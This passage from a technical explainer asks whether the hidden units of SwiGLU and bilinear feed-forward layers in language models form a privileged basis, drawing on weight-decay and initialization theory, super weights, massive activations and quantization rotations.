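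The result is weaker in ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Shi and Fu also tested four layers that computed with less precise numbers, and the median output error was between 0.3% and 4.6%. The median cosine between recovered and real gate directions was still above 0.9999, but the lowest was 0.05, in a Qwen layer that used BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. That recovered gate was almost perpendicular to the real one, even though the reconstructed layer's median error was below 5%. So when rounding hides small differences in output, the gate directions of at least some units can't be determined reliably from the layer's function.

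The tests used random input vectors rather than those a layer receives when a model reads text, and real inputs might reveal less about some gates. The tests also required direct access to a single layer, which a public language model service doesn't provide. The study supports privilege in the sense of identifiability but has no bearing on alignment.

### Training without Swish's odd part

If the odd part singles out the hidden units, we might ask how much a language model needs it. Pearce and colleagues ran an early experiment that bears on this in 2024, using TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model that had been through 3 trillion tokens of training. They used a version of Swish with an adjustable steepness β:

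Swish_β(z) = z·s(βz) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(βz/2)

Ordinary Swish has β = 1. Setting β to zero reduces it to z/2, which removes the odd part of every feed-forward layer and keeps the even part. Pearce and colleagues then continued training to recover the lost performance. Lowering β gradually during this training led to the same final loss as setting it to zero at the start.

| TinyLlama version | Validation loss |
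|---|---|
| Original SwiGLU model | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU model after 105 million more tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear model after 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear model after 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The bilinear model is better compared with the SwiGLU model that had extra training than with the original model, whose training data came from different sources than the text used here. The bilinear model's loss was still 0.06 higher after almost five times as many additional tokens, though it was still falling. The experiment shows that fairly little extra training is enough for a pretrained model to learn to work without the odd part. It doesn't show that the original model made little use of that part, or that the hidden units kept their functions. Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably.

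*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports a more recent experiment with a different gate, MemGLU. Its activation function is a constant times tanh(z)/cosh(z), which peaks at z = 0.88 and then falls towards zero. Each comparison used three pairs of training runs with matched starting weights and data. MemGLU's validation loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million, and the difference had the same sign in all three pairs at each size.

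MemGLU's activation function is odd, meaning that its value at −z is the negative of its value at z. Multiplying it by v·x gives a unit with the same activation at x and −x, so a MemGLU layer, like a bilinear one, has no odd part. Small models can therefore train about as well without the odd part, which fixes the units of a SwiGLU layer.

MemGLU still fixes its units in another way. Its activation function has an infinite series of odd powers, beginning z − (5/6)z³, so the layer's even part includes terms of degree 4, 6 and higher as well as the bilinear one. The argument from high powers applies to these terms and determines the gate weights up to sign. The sign stays free because reversing the signs of g and p together leaves a MemGLU unit unchanged. The two layers with nearly equal losses therefore both single out their units, so comparing their losses can't show whether a model benefits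 from this.

Changing the gate after training is much more harmful. In the trained SwiGLU models, setting the gate's output to zero wherever its reading exceeded 0.88 raised the validation loss by 0.40 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one. Holding the output at its value for a reading of 0.88 raised the loss by only 0.03 and 0.12. These models evidently rely on open gates staying open, and much less on the gate's output continuing to grow as the reading rises. The dependence was greater in the larger model, but two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, are too few to establish a trend.

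## Which of several equivalent factorizations does training find?

Training ends with one set of hidden units even when other sets would have the same loss on the training data. It may reach some kinds of set much more often than others, which researchers call an implicit bias. If training almost always led to the same hidden units, those units would be special in practice, even in a layer where infinitely many other sets could compute the same function.

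Two well-studied sources of such a bias are weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero, and very small initial weights. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

### What gradient flow conserves

A bilinear unit contributes (g·x)(v·x)p, so making g longer by 1% changes the loss L exactly as much as making v or p longer by 1%. In terms of gradients,

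g·∇L(g) = v·∇L(v) = p·∇L(p)

where ∇L(g) is the gradient of the loss with respect to g. Write ‖g‖ for the length of g. Under gradient flow, g changes at the rate −∇L(g), so ‖g‖² changes at the rate −2g·∇L(g). The other two squared lengths change at the same rate, and therefore

‖g‖² − ‖v‖² and ‖v‖² − ‖p‖²

stay constant throughout training. A unit that starts with squared lengths of 4, 1 and 1 can reach 7, 4 and 4, but it can never reach 4, 4 and 4.

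*Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2021) proves this rule for any smooth loss that depends only on a sum of terms like p⊗g⊗v. The loss of a bilinear layer has this form, because the layer's function depends only on that sum. The rule still holds when the layer is part of a larger network. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows that such laws can be found one block at a time in residual networks and transformers, and that a skip connection around a block doesn't change them.

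Both laws hold for ReGLU units. In SwiGLU and GeGLU, only v and p can be scaled by reciprocal factors without changing the function, so only ‖v‖² − ‖p‖² is constant.

Weight decay of strength λ adds −λg to the rate of change of g, and likewise for v and p. The differences then shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0002, plausible values for a language model, half of any difference disappears in about 17,000 steps. Weight decay thus drives the three lengths of a bilinear unit toward equality. In SwiGLU it does so only for v and p. (Equal lengths don't imply equal directions. Whether g and v also align matters for extreme activations, the subject of the next section.)

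### The cost of a hidden unit under weight decay

In gradient flow, weight decay amounts to adding ½λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. Leaving out the factor λ, each unit costs ½(‖g‖² + ‖v‖² + ‖p‖²). Rescaling the three vectors can lower this cost without changing the function, but it can't change the product of the lengths, c = ‖g‖‖v‖‖p‖, which we can call the unit's size. The average of three positive numbers is never less than the cube root of their product, so

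½(‖g‖² + ‖v‖² + ‖p‖²) ≥ (3/2)c^(2/3)

The two sides are equal when all three lengths are c^(1/3). Bazerque, Mateos and Giannakis (2013), in *Rank regularization and Bayesian inference for tensor completion and extrapolation*, used this relation to fill in missing entries of three-way data such as brain scans. Their printed formula has ½ in place of 3/2, which doesn't affect the argument. *Multiple Linked Tensor Factorization* (2025) gives the general rule that a squared penalty on N vectors per term becomes a penalty on the term's size raised to the power 2/N.

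Because the power is below 1, splitting the same work among several units increases the weight decay penalty. Replacing a bilinear unit with two copies of half the size raises the penalty by 26%, since 2·(½)^(2/3) ≈ 1.26. A plain ReLU unit has only two vectors, so its penalty is ‖g‖‖p‖, and splitting the unit doesn't change the penalty. Weight decay therefore discourages duplicate units more strongly in a bilinear layer than in a ReLU layer.

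Weight decay can also eliminate weak units completely. If all three of a unit's vectors have a small length ε, its contribution to the output is proportional to ε³, while its weight decay penalty is proportional to ε². Below some length, the unit adds more to the penalty than it can remove from the rest of the loss. Similarly, Bazerque and colleagues prove that the best solution for a whole tensor is exactly zero above a certain finite penalty strength. By contrast, in ordinary regression with a squared penalty, the coefficients reach zero only as the penalty strength becomes infinite.

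The table applies the cost formula to the examples from the section on single outputs.

| Output | Hidden units | Size of each unit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² − x₂² | (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) | 2 | 2.38 |
| x₁² − x₂² | x₁² and −x₂² | 1 | 3.00 |
| x₁² − x₂² | (1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² and −(0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)² | 2.13 | 4.96 |
| x₁² + x₂² | x₁² and x₂² | 1 | 3.00 |
| x₁² + x₂² | (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² and (−0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂)² | 1 | 3.00 |
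| x₁² + x₂² | x₁(x₁ + 2x₂) and x₂(x₂ − 2x₁) | 2.24 | 5.13 |

For x₁² − x₂², weight decay favors one product over two squares, because the single product has the smallest penalty of any set of units that computes the function. The absolute eigenvalues of one unit's interaction matrix add up to its size c, and those of the whole matrix Q add up to 2, so the sizes of the units must add up to at least 2. Each unit's penalty is proportional to the two-thirds power of its size, so the penalty for a total size of 2 is smallest when one unit supplies all of it.

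By the same reasoning, weight decay usually disfavors the eigendecomposition. If Q has a positive eigenvalue λ₁ and a negative eigenvalue −λ₂, one unit of size λ₁ + λ₂ can replace the two squares, and it has a smaller penalty because (λ₁ + λ₂)^(2/3) < λ₁^(2/3) + λ₂^(2/3). The eigenvectors of a single output can therefore be the hidden units with the smallest penalty only if its eigenvalues all have the same sign.

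For x₁² + x₂², the minimum weight-decay penalty is 3, and every pair of squares along perpendicular axes achieves it. Weight decay excludes the skewed pair in the last row, but rotating the perpendicular axes doesn't change the penalty, so their angle must depend on something else, such as the initial weights.

Weight decay can also resolve some of the ambiguities that remain when a layer has several outputs. In an earlier example, two units could compute the outputs x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ either directly or as mixtures, x₁(x₂ + x₃) and x₁(x₂ − x₃). Both pairs have a weight decay penalty of 3. But if the second output is 2x₁x₃, the penalty is 3.88 for the direct pair and 4.07 for the mixed pair. In general, when units share a reading vector, the penalty is smallest when their other two sets of weights are the singular vectors of the matrix those weights form. These vectors are unique if the singular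 values differ.

The result is different in SwiGLU, where the length of g affects the function. A unit's minimum weight-decay penalty is ½‖g‖² + ‖v‖‖p‖. A duplicate unit needs a second copy of g, so duplicates still increase the penalty. But among units with identical gates, we can rotate the value and output weights together without changing the sum of their squares, so weight decay doesn't favor any basis within such a group.

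### Growth from small initial weights

Training can favor few units even without weight decay, provided that the weights start close to zero. Razin and colleagues derive how fast a unit grows in this case. If its three lengths are equal, its size c changes at the rate

dc/dt = 3γc^(4/3)

where γ measures how closely the unit's contribution points in the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. Larger units therefore grow faster, and even their relative rate of growth is higher.

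For example, two units with γ = 1 whose weight vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 0.2 have sizes of 0.001 and 0.008, a ratio of 8. The equation implies that the inverse of each length falls at the same constant rate, starting from 10 for the smaller unit and 5 for the larger. When the larger unit's vectors reach length 1, the smaller unit's vectors have reached only 0.17, and the ratio of the sizes is 216. The larger unit can therefore fit its part of the target before the smaller one has contributed much. Another unit then grows to fit the remaining error.

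Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, had already found the corresponding law for a product of N matrices. Its singular values grow at a rate proportional to their size to the power 2 − 2/N. With two matrices the power is 1, so the ratio of a larger singular value to a smaller one stays the same. With three matrices the power is 4/3, the same as for a bilinear unit, so the ratio increases. When they trained such products on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries of a random rank-5 matrix, a few singular values grew large while the rest stayed small, and the contrast was sharper with three matrices than with two.

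Razin and colleagues ran a similar test on tensors. The target was a 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 array made from five terms, and the training data again contained 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. The model had 1,000 components, but when the initial weights were small enough, only five grew substantially, and the model reconstructed the missing entries accurately. A later experiment in *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2022) used three vectors per component, as in a bilinear layer, and also recovered a target made from five terms, with a reconstruction error of 0.001.

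With 1,000 components, infinitely many sets of weights could produce the same array. But by the uniqueness theorems, a typical array of this kind has only one decomposition into five terms, so a model that reproduces it exactly with five components must have found the original terms. A preference for few units can therefore make the hidden units unique even in a layer much wider than necessary.

Small initial weights and weight decay can lead to different solutions. For a product of two matrices, minimizing the sum of squared weights is equivalent to minimizing the sum of the product's singular values. Arora and colleagues compared the matrices that minimize this sum with those that gradient descent found from small initial weights. When the training data contained few entries, gradient descent found matrices with lower effective rank but a larger sum of singular values. They concluded that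 a full account may need to follow the course of training, because no single norm seems to describe its result.

### Where the initial weights decide

The two small examples show when chance can affect which factorization training finds. Suppose the loss is the squared error in the entries of Q, the weights start very small, and one unit's weights have grown much larger than the others'.

For x₁² − x₂², this unit has approximately g = (a, b) and v = (a, −b), so it computes p(a²x₁² − b²x₂²). If a is larger than b, the unit fits the x₁² term before the −x₂² term, and the remaining error makes b grow faster than a. As the error vanishes, a and b become equal, and the unit computes the single product (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which weight decay also favors.

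For x₁² + x₂², the leading unit has g and v both close to some vector u, so it computes p(u·x)². The error changes the length of u but not its direction, so the unit keeps the direction it had when it became the leading unit. Another unit then fits the square along the perpendicular direction. The initial weights therefore determine the orientation of the pair.

Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, work out the whole course of training for targets in which each term is built from three or more vectors and the corresponding vectors of different terms are perpendicular. In the limit of very small initial weights, each pairing of a unit with a target term has its own starting time, which depends on the unit's initial weights and is earlier for larger terms. The unit in the earliest pair quickly learns the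 whole term, and neither can then be paired again. The same then happens with the earliest pair still available.

If there are at least as many units as terms, every term gets its own unit. The initial weights determine which unit learns which term, and when, but every training run finds the same units up to their order. If there are fewer units than terms, the initial weights also determine which terms the model learns, and these may not be the largest. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, had earlier observed that training often fits larger terms first, and proved that a slightly modified gradient flow recovers every term when the target's terms are perpendicular.

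Yarotsky and colleagues also apply their theory to addition modulo p, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face. Each hidden unit in their network multiplies a weight for the input x by a weight for the input y, and the product contributes to the output for each possible answer. With complex weights, the problem splits into perpendicular terms, one for each Fourier frequency, and each term gets one hidden unit.

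Real weights make the outcome less definite. Each pair of opposite frequencies forms a block that needs three real units. In one run with p = 5 and seven units, one unit learned the constant term, three learned one pair of nonzero frequencies, and three learned the other pair. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that training generally follows this pattern, with units joining a block in stages while those already in it readjust.

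More than one set of three units can compute the same block. The block depends on x and y only through the sum of their two angles, so shifting the units' waves for x forward by some angle and their waves for y back by the same angle leaves the block unchanged. The shift also doesn't change the length of any weight vector, so weight decay doesn't favor one set over the other. An analyst comparing two training runs might therefore find the same frequencies but different phases.

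### How far this is from training a transformer

Standard initial weights are much larger than these theories require. Lyu and colleagues analyze a common scheme in which gate and value weights have variance 1/n for n inputs, and output weights have variance 1/m for m hidden units. In a layer with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, ‖g‖² and ‖v‖² would start near 1 and ‖p‖² near 0.29. In the tensor experiment with 1,000 components, the smallest initial vectors were about 0.016 long. With larger starting weights, thousands of units can contribute from the beginning. In the very wide networks that Lyu and colleagues study, small changes to many units can together fit the data, so no unit has to grow from almost nothing. Their theory therefore doesn't predict what each unit will compute.

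Adam is a bigger departure because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. The inner products in the conservation argument no longer give the rates at which the lengths change, so the differences between squared lengths aren't constant. AdamW applies weight decay as a separate step, which still shrinks these differences, but Adam's updates can create new ones. AdamW also doesn't exactly minimize the loss plus the penalty calculated above.

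Adam also weakens the advantage of larger units. As long as the gradients keep the same signs, it moves every weight at about the same speed, however small its gradient. Take the earlier example of two units with vectors of lengths 0.1 and 0.2, and suppose all their lengths grow at the same speed. When the larger unit's vectors reach length 1, the smaller unit's have reached 0.9, compared with 0.17 under gradient flow. The ratio of the units' sizes has fallen from 8 to 1.4. This calculation is simplified, but it gives a reason to doubt that units in a transformer grow one at a time, as they do in these theories.

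In the same simplified setting, Adam isn't rotation-invariant either. For x₁² + x₂², it would increase both entries of u at equal speed, turning u toward a diagonal whatever its initial direction. Adam could thus favor particular hidden units where gradient flow favors none, but this argument gives no reason to expect those units to match meaningful features.

The proofs also need simple targets. The 2021 theorem by Razin and colleagues shows that a model starting from tiny weights behaves for a long time as if it had only one component. It assumes that one component starts far enough ahead of the others, that the vectors within each component have equal lengths, and that the loss limits the influence of large errors. *Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* (2024) analyzes finite steps instead of gradient flow, but it uses a different kind of tensor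 product with its own definition of rank. A language model's layer has no fixed target, because its inputs and its effect on the loss change as the other layers learn. There is also no known reason to expect that the function it should compute needs far fewer units than the layer has.

### Comparing separate training runs

A more direct approach is to train the same architecture from several random seeds and compare the hidden units. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) did this for image networks, with five seeds per architecture, and measured how well sets of neurons in one network matched sets in another. The match was very poor in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks. It was better near the input and sometimes near the output, where two accurate networks must agree anyway. These results are evidence against the idea that training always finds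 the same units, but the networks were not gated language models, and their layers may also have computed different functions from one seed to another.

Evidence from transformers is more encouraging but indirect. When Li and Shen aligned two small Pythia models, as described earlier, averaging their weights did little damage. That would be hard to explain if one model's hidden units had no counterparts in the other. However, Pythia's feed-forward layers are ungated GELU layers, and the alignment also transformed the attention layers and the residual stream. Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvectors of bilinear layers from different runs, but not the hidden units.

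A direct test for SwiGLU models could run two separately trained models on the same text and pair their units one to one by the absolute correlation of their activations. The test would then need to repeat the pairing after randomly rotating one model's hidden vector. If the original units matched no better than the rotated ones, the two models might contain similar information, but training would not have put it in the same basis. A clearly better match would show that training repeatedly finds particular units.

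### Few units are not always readable units

Even if every training run found the same few units, they might be hard to understand. Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure two separate, meaningful features, and the layer has to compute x₁² − x₂². Separate units for x₁² and x₂² would give each feature its own neuron. But weight decay and small initial weights both favor the single unit (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂), each of whose factors mixes the two features.

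Weight decay doesn't always favor the fewest units either, because their sizes also count. In the earlier 2-by-2 matrix multiplication example, each of the usual method's eight hidden units multiplies one entry of A by one entry of B. Each has size 1, so their total penalty is 12. Strassen's seven units read and write sums of several entries, and their total penalty is 17.3. Here weight decay favors the eight units, which are also easier to interpret.

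However, it doesn't favor the individual entries of A and B. The change of basis that gave alternatives to Strassen's units also works for the usual method. If the change is a rotation, the total penalty on the eight new units is still 12, although each unit generally takes mixtures of entries as input.

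## Do extreme activations in SwiGLU layers show a privileged basis?

On a few tokens, one or two hidden units in an early SwiGLU layer can take values more than a hundred times larger than the average unit's. This is some evidence for a privileged basis, because a random rotation of the hidden vector would spread the large value over all the coordinates and none of them would stand out. But products of random numbers also have heavy tails, and the units with the most extreme values do an unusual job.

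### What chance alone produces

Kurtosis, which Elhage and colleagues used to detect heavy tails in the residual stream, can do the same for the hidden units. For one token with hidden activations h₁, …, hₙ and mean m, it is

K = average of (hᵢ − m)⁴ ÷ [average of (hᵢ − m)²]²

If one unit has a large value and all the others are near zero, K is close to n. Randomly rotating the same vector brings K close to 3, the value for a normal distribution.

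A baseline of 3 is too low for a gated layer, because even random weights give a higher kurtosis. With random weights, the gate and value readings g and v for any fixed input are independent draws from normal distributions. If both have variance 1, their product has variance 1 and its fourth power averages 3 × 3 = 9, so the kurtosis is 9. If g and v are equal, the product is a squared normal variable. Its variance is 2 and the fourth power of its deviation from the mean averages 60, so the kurtosis is 60/2² = 15. The same kind of calculation gives the other rows.

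| Hidden activations with random weights | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Linear | 3 |
| Plain ReLU | 5.4 |
| Bilinear, g and v independent | 9 |
| Bilinear, g = v | 15 |
| ReGLU | 18 |
| SwiGLU, gate readings with variance 1 | about 22 |

An untrained SwiGLU layer therefore has a kurtosis of about 22, which drops to about 3 under rotation. This contrast comes from the elementwise product in the layer's formula, not from learned features. It also doesn't measure how strongly the formula singles out the units, because a plain ReLU layer has a much lower kurtosis and allows no rotations either.

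Large individual values can also arise by chance. The largest of 8,192 independent normal variables is typically just under 4 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of 8,192 products of two such variables is typically nearly 8. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) compares outlying activations with the average magnitude in the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using 100 prompts. In most layers the mean ratio was between 5 and 10. Chance is enough to explain those ratios, because in a random bilinear layer with 5,000 units, roughly the width of this model's layers, the largest product would be about 11 times the average magnitude. In layers 2, 3 and 21, however, the ratios were too high for chance to explain, with means between 41 and 52 and maxima of 178 to 233.

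Two further problems affect kurtosis even when the baseline is right. One is that a unit's value weights v can be scaled up and its output weights p scaled down by the same factor without changing the layer's output. If we triple the value weights of half the units in a random bilinear layer and divide their output weights by three, the kurtosis rises from 9 to 14.8. Measuring the length of each unit's contribution hp instead of h avoids this. The other problem is averaging over tokens. Suppose one unit dominates the first token of a 1,000-token text, giving that token a kurtosis of 8,000, while every other token has the random value of 22. The average is then 30, which looks like a moderately heavy tail at every token even though only one is unusual.

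### Spikes at the input of the output projection

Much of what we know about extreme hidden activations comes from attempts to run models with less precise numbers. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values. If these have to cover the range from -1,000 to 1,000 evenly, neighboring values are about 8 apart, and every activation smaller than about 4 in magnitude rounds to zero.

Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, ran 512 text samples through several models and recorded the largest input to each linear map. In models with gated layers, the inputs to the output projection were very large in some early and late layers. In models with plain feed-forward layers, they stayed modest, although the residual stream still contained large values. These spikes occurred at a couple of tokens in each text, such as the beginning-of-text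 marker, a newline or an apostrophe, and usually only at the token's first occurrence.

Yang and colleagues then ranked the linear maps by how far their most extreme token exceeded the median token, and reduced the precision of activations in only four maps at a time.

| Model | Perplexity at full precision | Four most extreme maps rounded | Four middle maps rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7.37 | 11.77 | 7.38 |
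| LLaMA-2-13B | 6.84 | 15.09 | 6.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.35 | 69.45 | 8.35 |
| Gemma-7B | 10.85 | 85.83 | 10.94 |

The damage shows that these activations are hard to round. It doesn't measure how much information the spikes themselves carry, because rounding with a scale set by a spike also erases the small activations of every other token.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) located the responsible weights more precisely. In the third layer of Llama-7B, hidden unit 7003 has a spike, and one of its output weights connects it to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. Setting that weight to zero cut the average accuracy on seven tasks from 70% to 35% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights cut accuracy by less than one percentage point.

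Yu and colleagues call such an entry a super weight. Most of the models they examined have at most three. Phi-3-mini has six, but these belong to only two hidden units, which both write to the same three coordinates. In the two fine-tuned models they mention, the super weights are in the same places as in the base models.

This ablation is better evidence about single units than activation size is, because rescaling v and p can't change the effect of deleting an output weight. But when Yu and colleagues deleted the weight and restored the extreme value in the residual stream by hand, average accuracy recovered only to about 50%. The model therefore depends on the weight for more than producing that value, perhaps because the weight also affects ordinary tokens.

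### From one hidden unit to a massive activation

The value at coordinate 3968 is a massive activation, an outlier in the residual stream rather than in the hidden units. Yu and colleagues credit *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) with first describing these values, which keep the same position and nearly the same size through many layers. Deleting the super weight reduced the massive activation in Llama-7B by 75%.

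A more recent paper, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traces how extreme activations arise in seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward layers add the extreme values, skip connections carry them through the later layers, and one or a few layers near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer adds the extreme values. For each affected output coordinate, the interaction matrix has one eigenvalue far larger than the rest, and the corresponding eigenvector s is almost the same for all of these coordinates. The layer therefore adds a multiple of (s·x)² to each of them, so they rise together in nearly fixed proportions.

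Squaring a reading greatly widens the range of possible outputs. Normalization fixes the length of x before it enters the layer (apart from learned scale factors), so the size of the reading depends on the angle between x and s. With 4,096 inputs, a random x has a typical cosine of about 1/64 with s. A reading of x along s can be at most about 64 times its typical size, but the squared reading can be 4,096 times its typical size. The 64-fold range applies to a plain ReLU unit, and the 4,096-fold range applies to a gated unit with aligned weights.

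*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* connects this quadratic function to specific hidden units. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token's input to the second feed-forward layer had one outlying coordinate, number 894, with a value of about 8.8. In the example the paper gives, all the others were below 2. If we let a single input coordinate x_c become very large and positive, a SwiGLU unit's contribution approaches

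x_c²·g_c·v_c·p

when g_c, its gate weight for that coordinate, is positive, and becomes negligible by comparison when g_c is negative. For coordinate 894, one unit out of 8,192, number 1417, supplies 99.98% of the total squared size of these contributions. The calculation uses only the weights, and the rescaling of v and p cancels out of it.

The paper also reports a test of the layer on random inputs. Giving coordinate 894 the largest value produced massive activations, but giving that value to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

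The table lists hidden units that the two studies identified with different methods.

| Model | Layer | Hidden units | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | third | 7003 | Yu and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | third, fifth | 808, 2723 | Yu and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B | second | 7890 | Yu and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B | second | 7890, 10411 | *Massive Activation Gating Channel* |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | second | 1417 | *Massive Activation Gating Channel* |
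| Qwen2.5-1.5B | second | 3295, 3750, 5601 | *Massive Activation Gating Channel* |
| QwQ-32B | fifth | 1368, 11696 | *Massive Activation Gating Channel* |

Both studies found unit 7890 in LLaMA-2-7B, so the result doesn't depend on one search method. The formula also helps explain how Qwen2.5-1.5B can produce massive activations even though most of its large gate readings are negative. The few units responsible have open gates, so they can still be close to quadratic.

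Even here, the layer's function does not always determine the individual units well. The units listed together for one model respond to the same input coordinate and write in similar directions, so they come close to the exception for parallel output vectors. On spike tokens, the function of the LLaMA-2-7B layer therefore does little to constrain how much units 7890 and 10411 each contribute. This ambiguity doesn't arise in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where one unit produces nearly all of the layer's output on those tokens.

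Mixture-of-experts models, which split each feed-forward layer into many smaller ones called experts and use a few per token, can also depend heavily on a few components. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. The outputs of such experts contain rare but extreme values.

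### Do the gate and value weights align?

If g and v point the same way, a SwiGLU unit computes nearly (g·x)² when its gate is open. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* that long training causes this alignment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in FP8, an 8-bit format with a narrow range. Sporadic outliers appeared after about 200 billion tokens, and the training loss diverged after about 220 billion. According to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, which has the same title, the gate and value weights start uncorrelated and are correlated by the time outliers are frequent.

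Fishman and colleagues support this with a theorem about a unit at the end of training with weight decay of strength λ. They assume that every gate reading is so large, in either direction, that the sigmoid is flat. Let δₙ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's activation on example n, and let A be the sum of s(g·xₙ)δₙxₙxₙᵀ over the examples. Setting the gradients for v and g to zero gives

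Ag + λv = 0 and Av + λg = 0

Adding and subtracting these equations gives A(g + v) = −λ(g + v) and A(g − v) = λ(g − v). If λ is not an eigenvalue of A, then g = v, and if −λ is not an eigenvalue, then g = −v. The theorem's conclusion is that g and v become equal or opposite.

That conclusion fails if A has both eigenvalues, which can happen when a unit has to produce outputs of both signs. One example has two training inputs, (L, 0) and (0, L), with target outputs L² and −L² for a large L, and a loss equal to half the squared error. The unit with g = (a, a) and v = (a, −a) satisfies both equations when a² = 1 − λ/L⁴, but its gate and value weights are perpendicular. This agrees with the previous section, where weight decay favored the single unit (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) for the output x₁² − x₂².

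An aligned unit, by contrast, can produce large activations of only one sign. This suits a unit that always pushes the same few coordinates in the same direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports nearly collinear gate and value weights in the units with abnormally large output weights. The theorem gives no reason to expect alignment in units whose value readings must take both signs.

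Alignment also explains only part of the size of a large spike. For fixed lengths of g, v and x, the largest possible value of (g·x)(v·x) is ½(g·v + ‖g‖‖v‖)‖x‖², which only doubles when perpendicular weights are turned until they are parallel. Quadratic growth doesn't require alignment either, since doubling x quadruples the activation of any unit with an open gate and a nonzero v·x. A spike hundreds of times the usual size also needs long weight vectors, or an input that points unusually close to them.

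Weight decay isn't necessary for extreme values either. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens. The largest residual activation was 3,818 with the usual weight decay and 12,275 without it. Longer training didn't reliably increase it, since a model trained on 200 billion tokens reached only 1,848. These figures are for the residual stream, while Fishman and colleagues studied the SwiGLU outputs, so both results can be right.

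Fishman and colleagues prevented the divergence with Smooth-SwiGLU, which scales each hidden unit separately before rounding and leaves the layer's function the same. Its success shows that the units' different scales were part of the problem. Other architectures can have the same problem. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) notes evidence that gated units in general and normalization layers placed before each block both amplify outliers.

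### Why the rotation happens at run time

Another way to deal with outliers is to rotate them away. *QuaRot* (2024) uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. For four hidden activations, one such rotation is

½ × the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1)

It turns (100, 2, −1, 1) into (51, 48, 51, 50). The sum of squares is the same, but a single scale now suits all four numbers. In a layer with 8,192 units, a single spike of 1,000 becomes 8,192 values with a magnitude of about 11.

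Since the residual stream is free to rotate, a rotation there can go into the weights that write to it and the inverse into the weights that read from it, with no extra computation. (The learned scale factors in the normalization have to move into the neighboring weights first.)

In a gated layer, only the inverse rotation can be merged into the existing weights. If H is the rotation, h is the hidden vector and W is the matrix whose columns are the output weights, then Wh = (WHᵀ)(Hh), so the inverse rotation can be merged into the output projection. Merging the rotation itself would require gate and value weights that produce Hh as an elementwise product, and the proof in the section on weight symmetries shows that this is not possible in general. The model must therefore compute h in its original basis, multiply it by H, and only then round it and apply the output projection.

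The extra step adds little computation. Multiplying by a Hadamard matrix of size 8,192 takes about 106,000 additions and subtractions with a fast algorithm, while the output projection of LLaMA-3.2-1B takes 16.8 million multiplications. *QuaRot* reports that, with these rotations, LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its performance on downstream tasks at 4 bits, and the Llama 2 models lost none at 6 or 8 bits.

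The need for a run-time step is a practical consequence of the formula test, and it would remain if the layer had no outliers or were a plain ReLU layer. Good performance after rotation is not evidence about whether features align with units, because the rotated vector, before rounding, contains exactly the same information as the original.

### What the extreme units do

A unit that spikes on the first token of nearly every text carries little information about the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position. In all seven models, 98.4% to 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it whatever follows. This map turns the token's vector toward the direction s.

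Normalization then makes these tokens nearly identical. A few huge coordinates determine the length of the vector, so dividing by that length shrinks the other coordinates to almost zero. After the second layer of Llama 2 7B, different spike tokens have cosine similarities close to 1. Later layers therefore receive an almost constant vector from these tokens, which acts much like a bias term.

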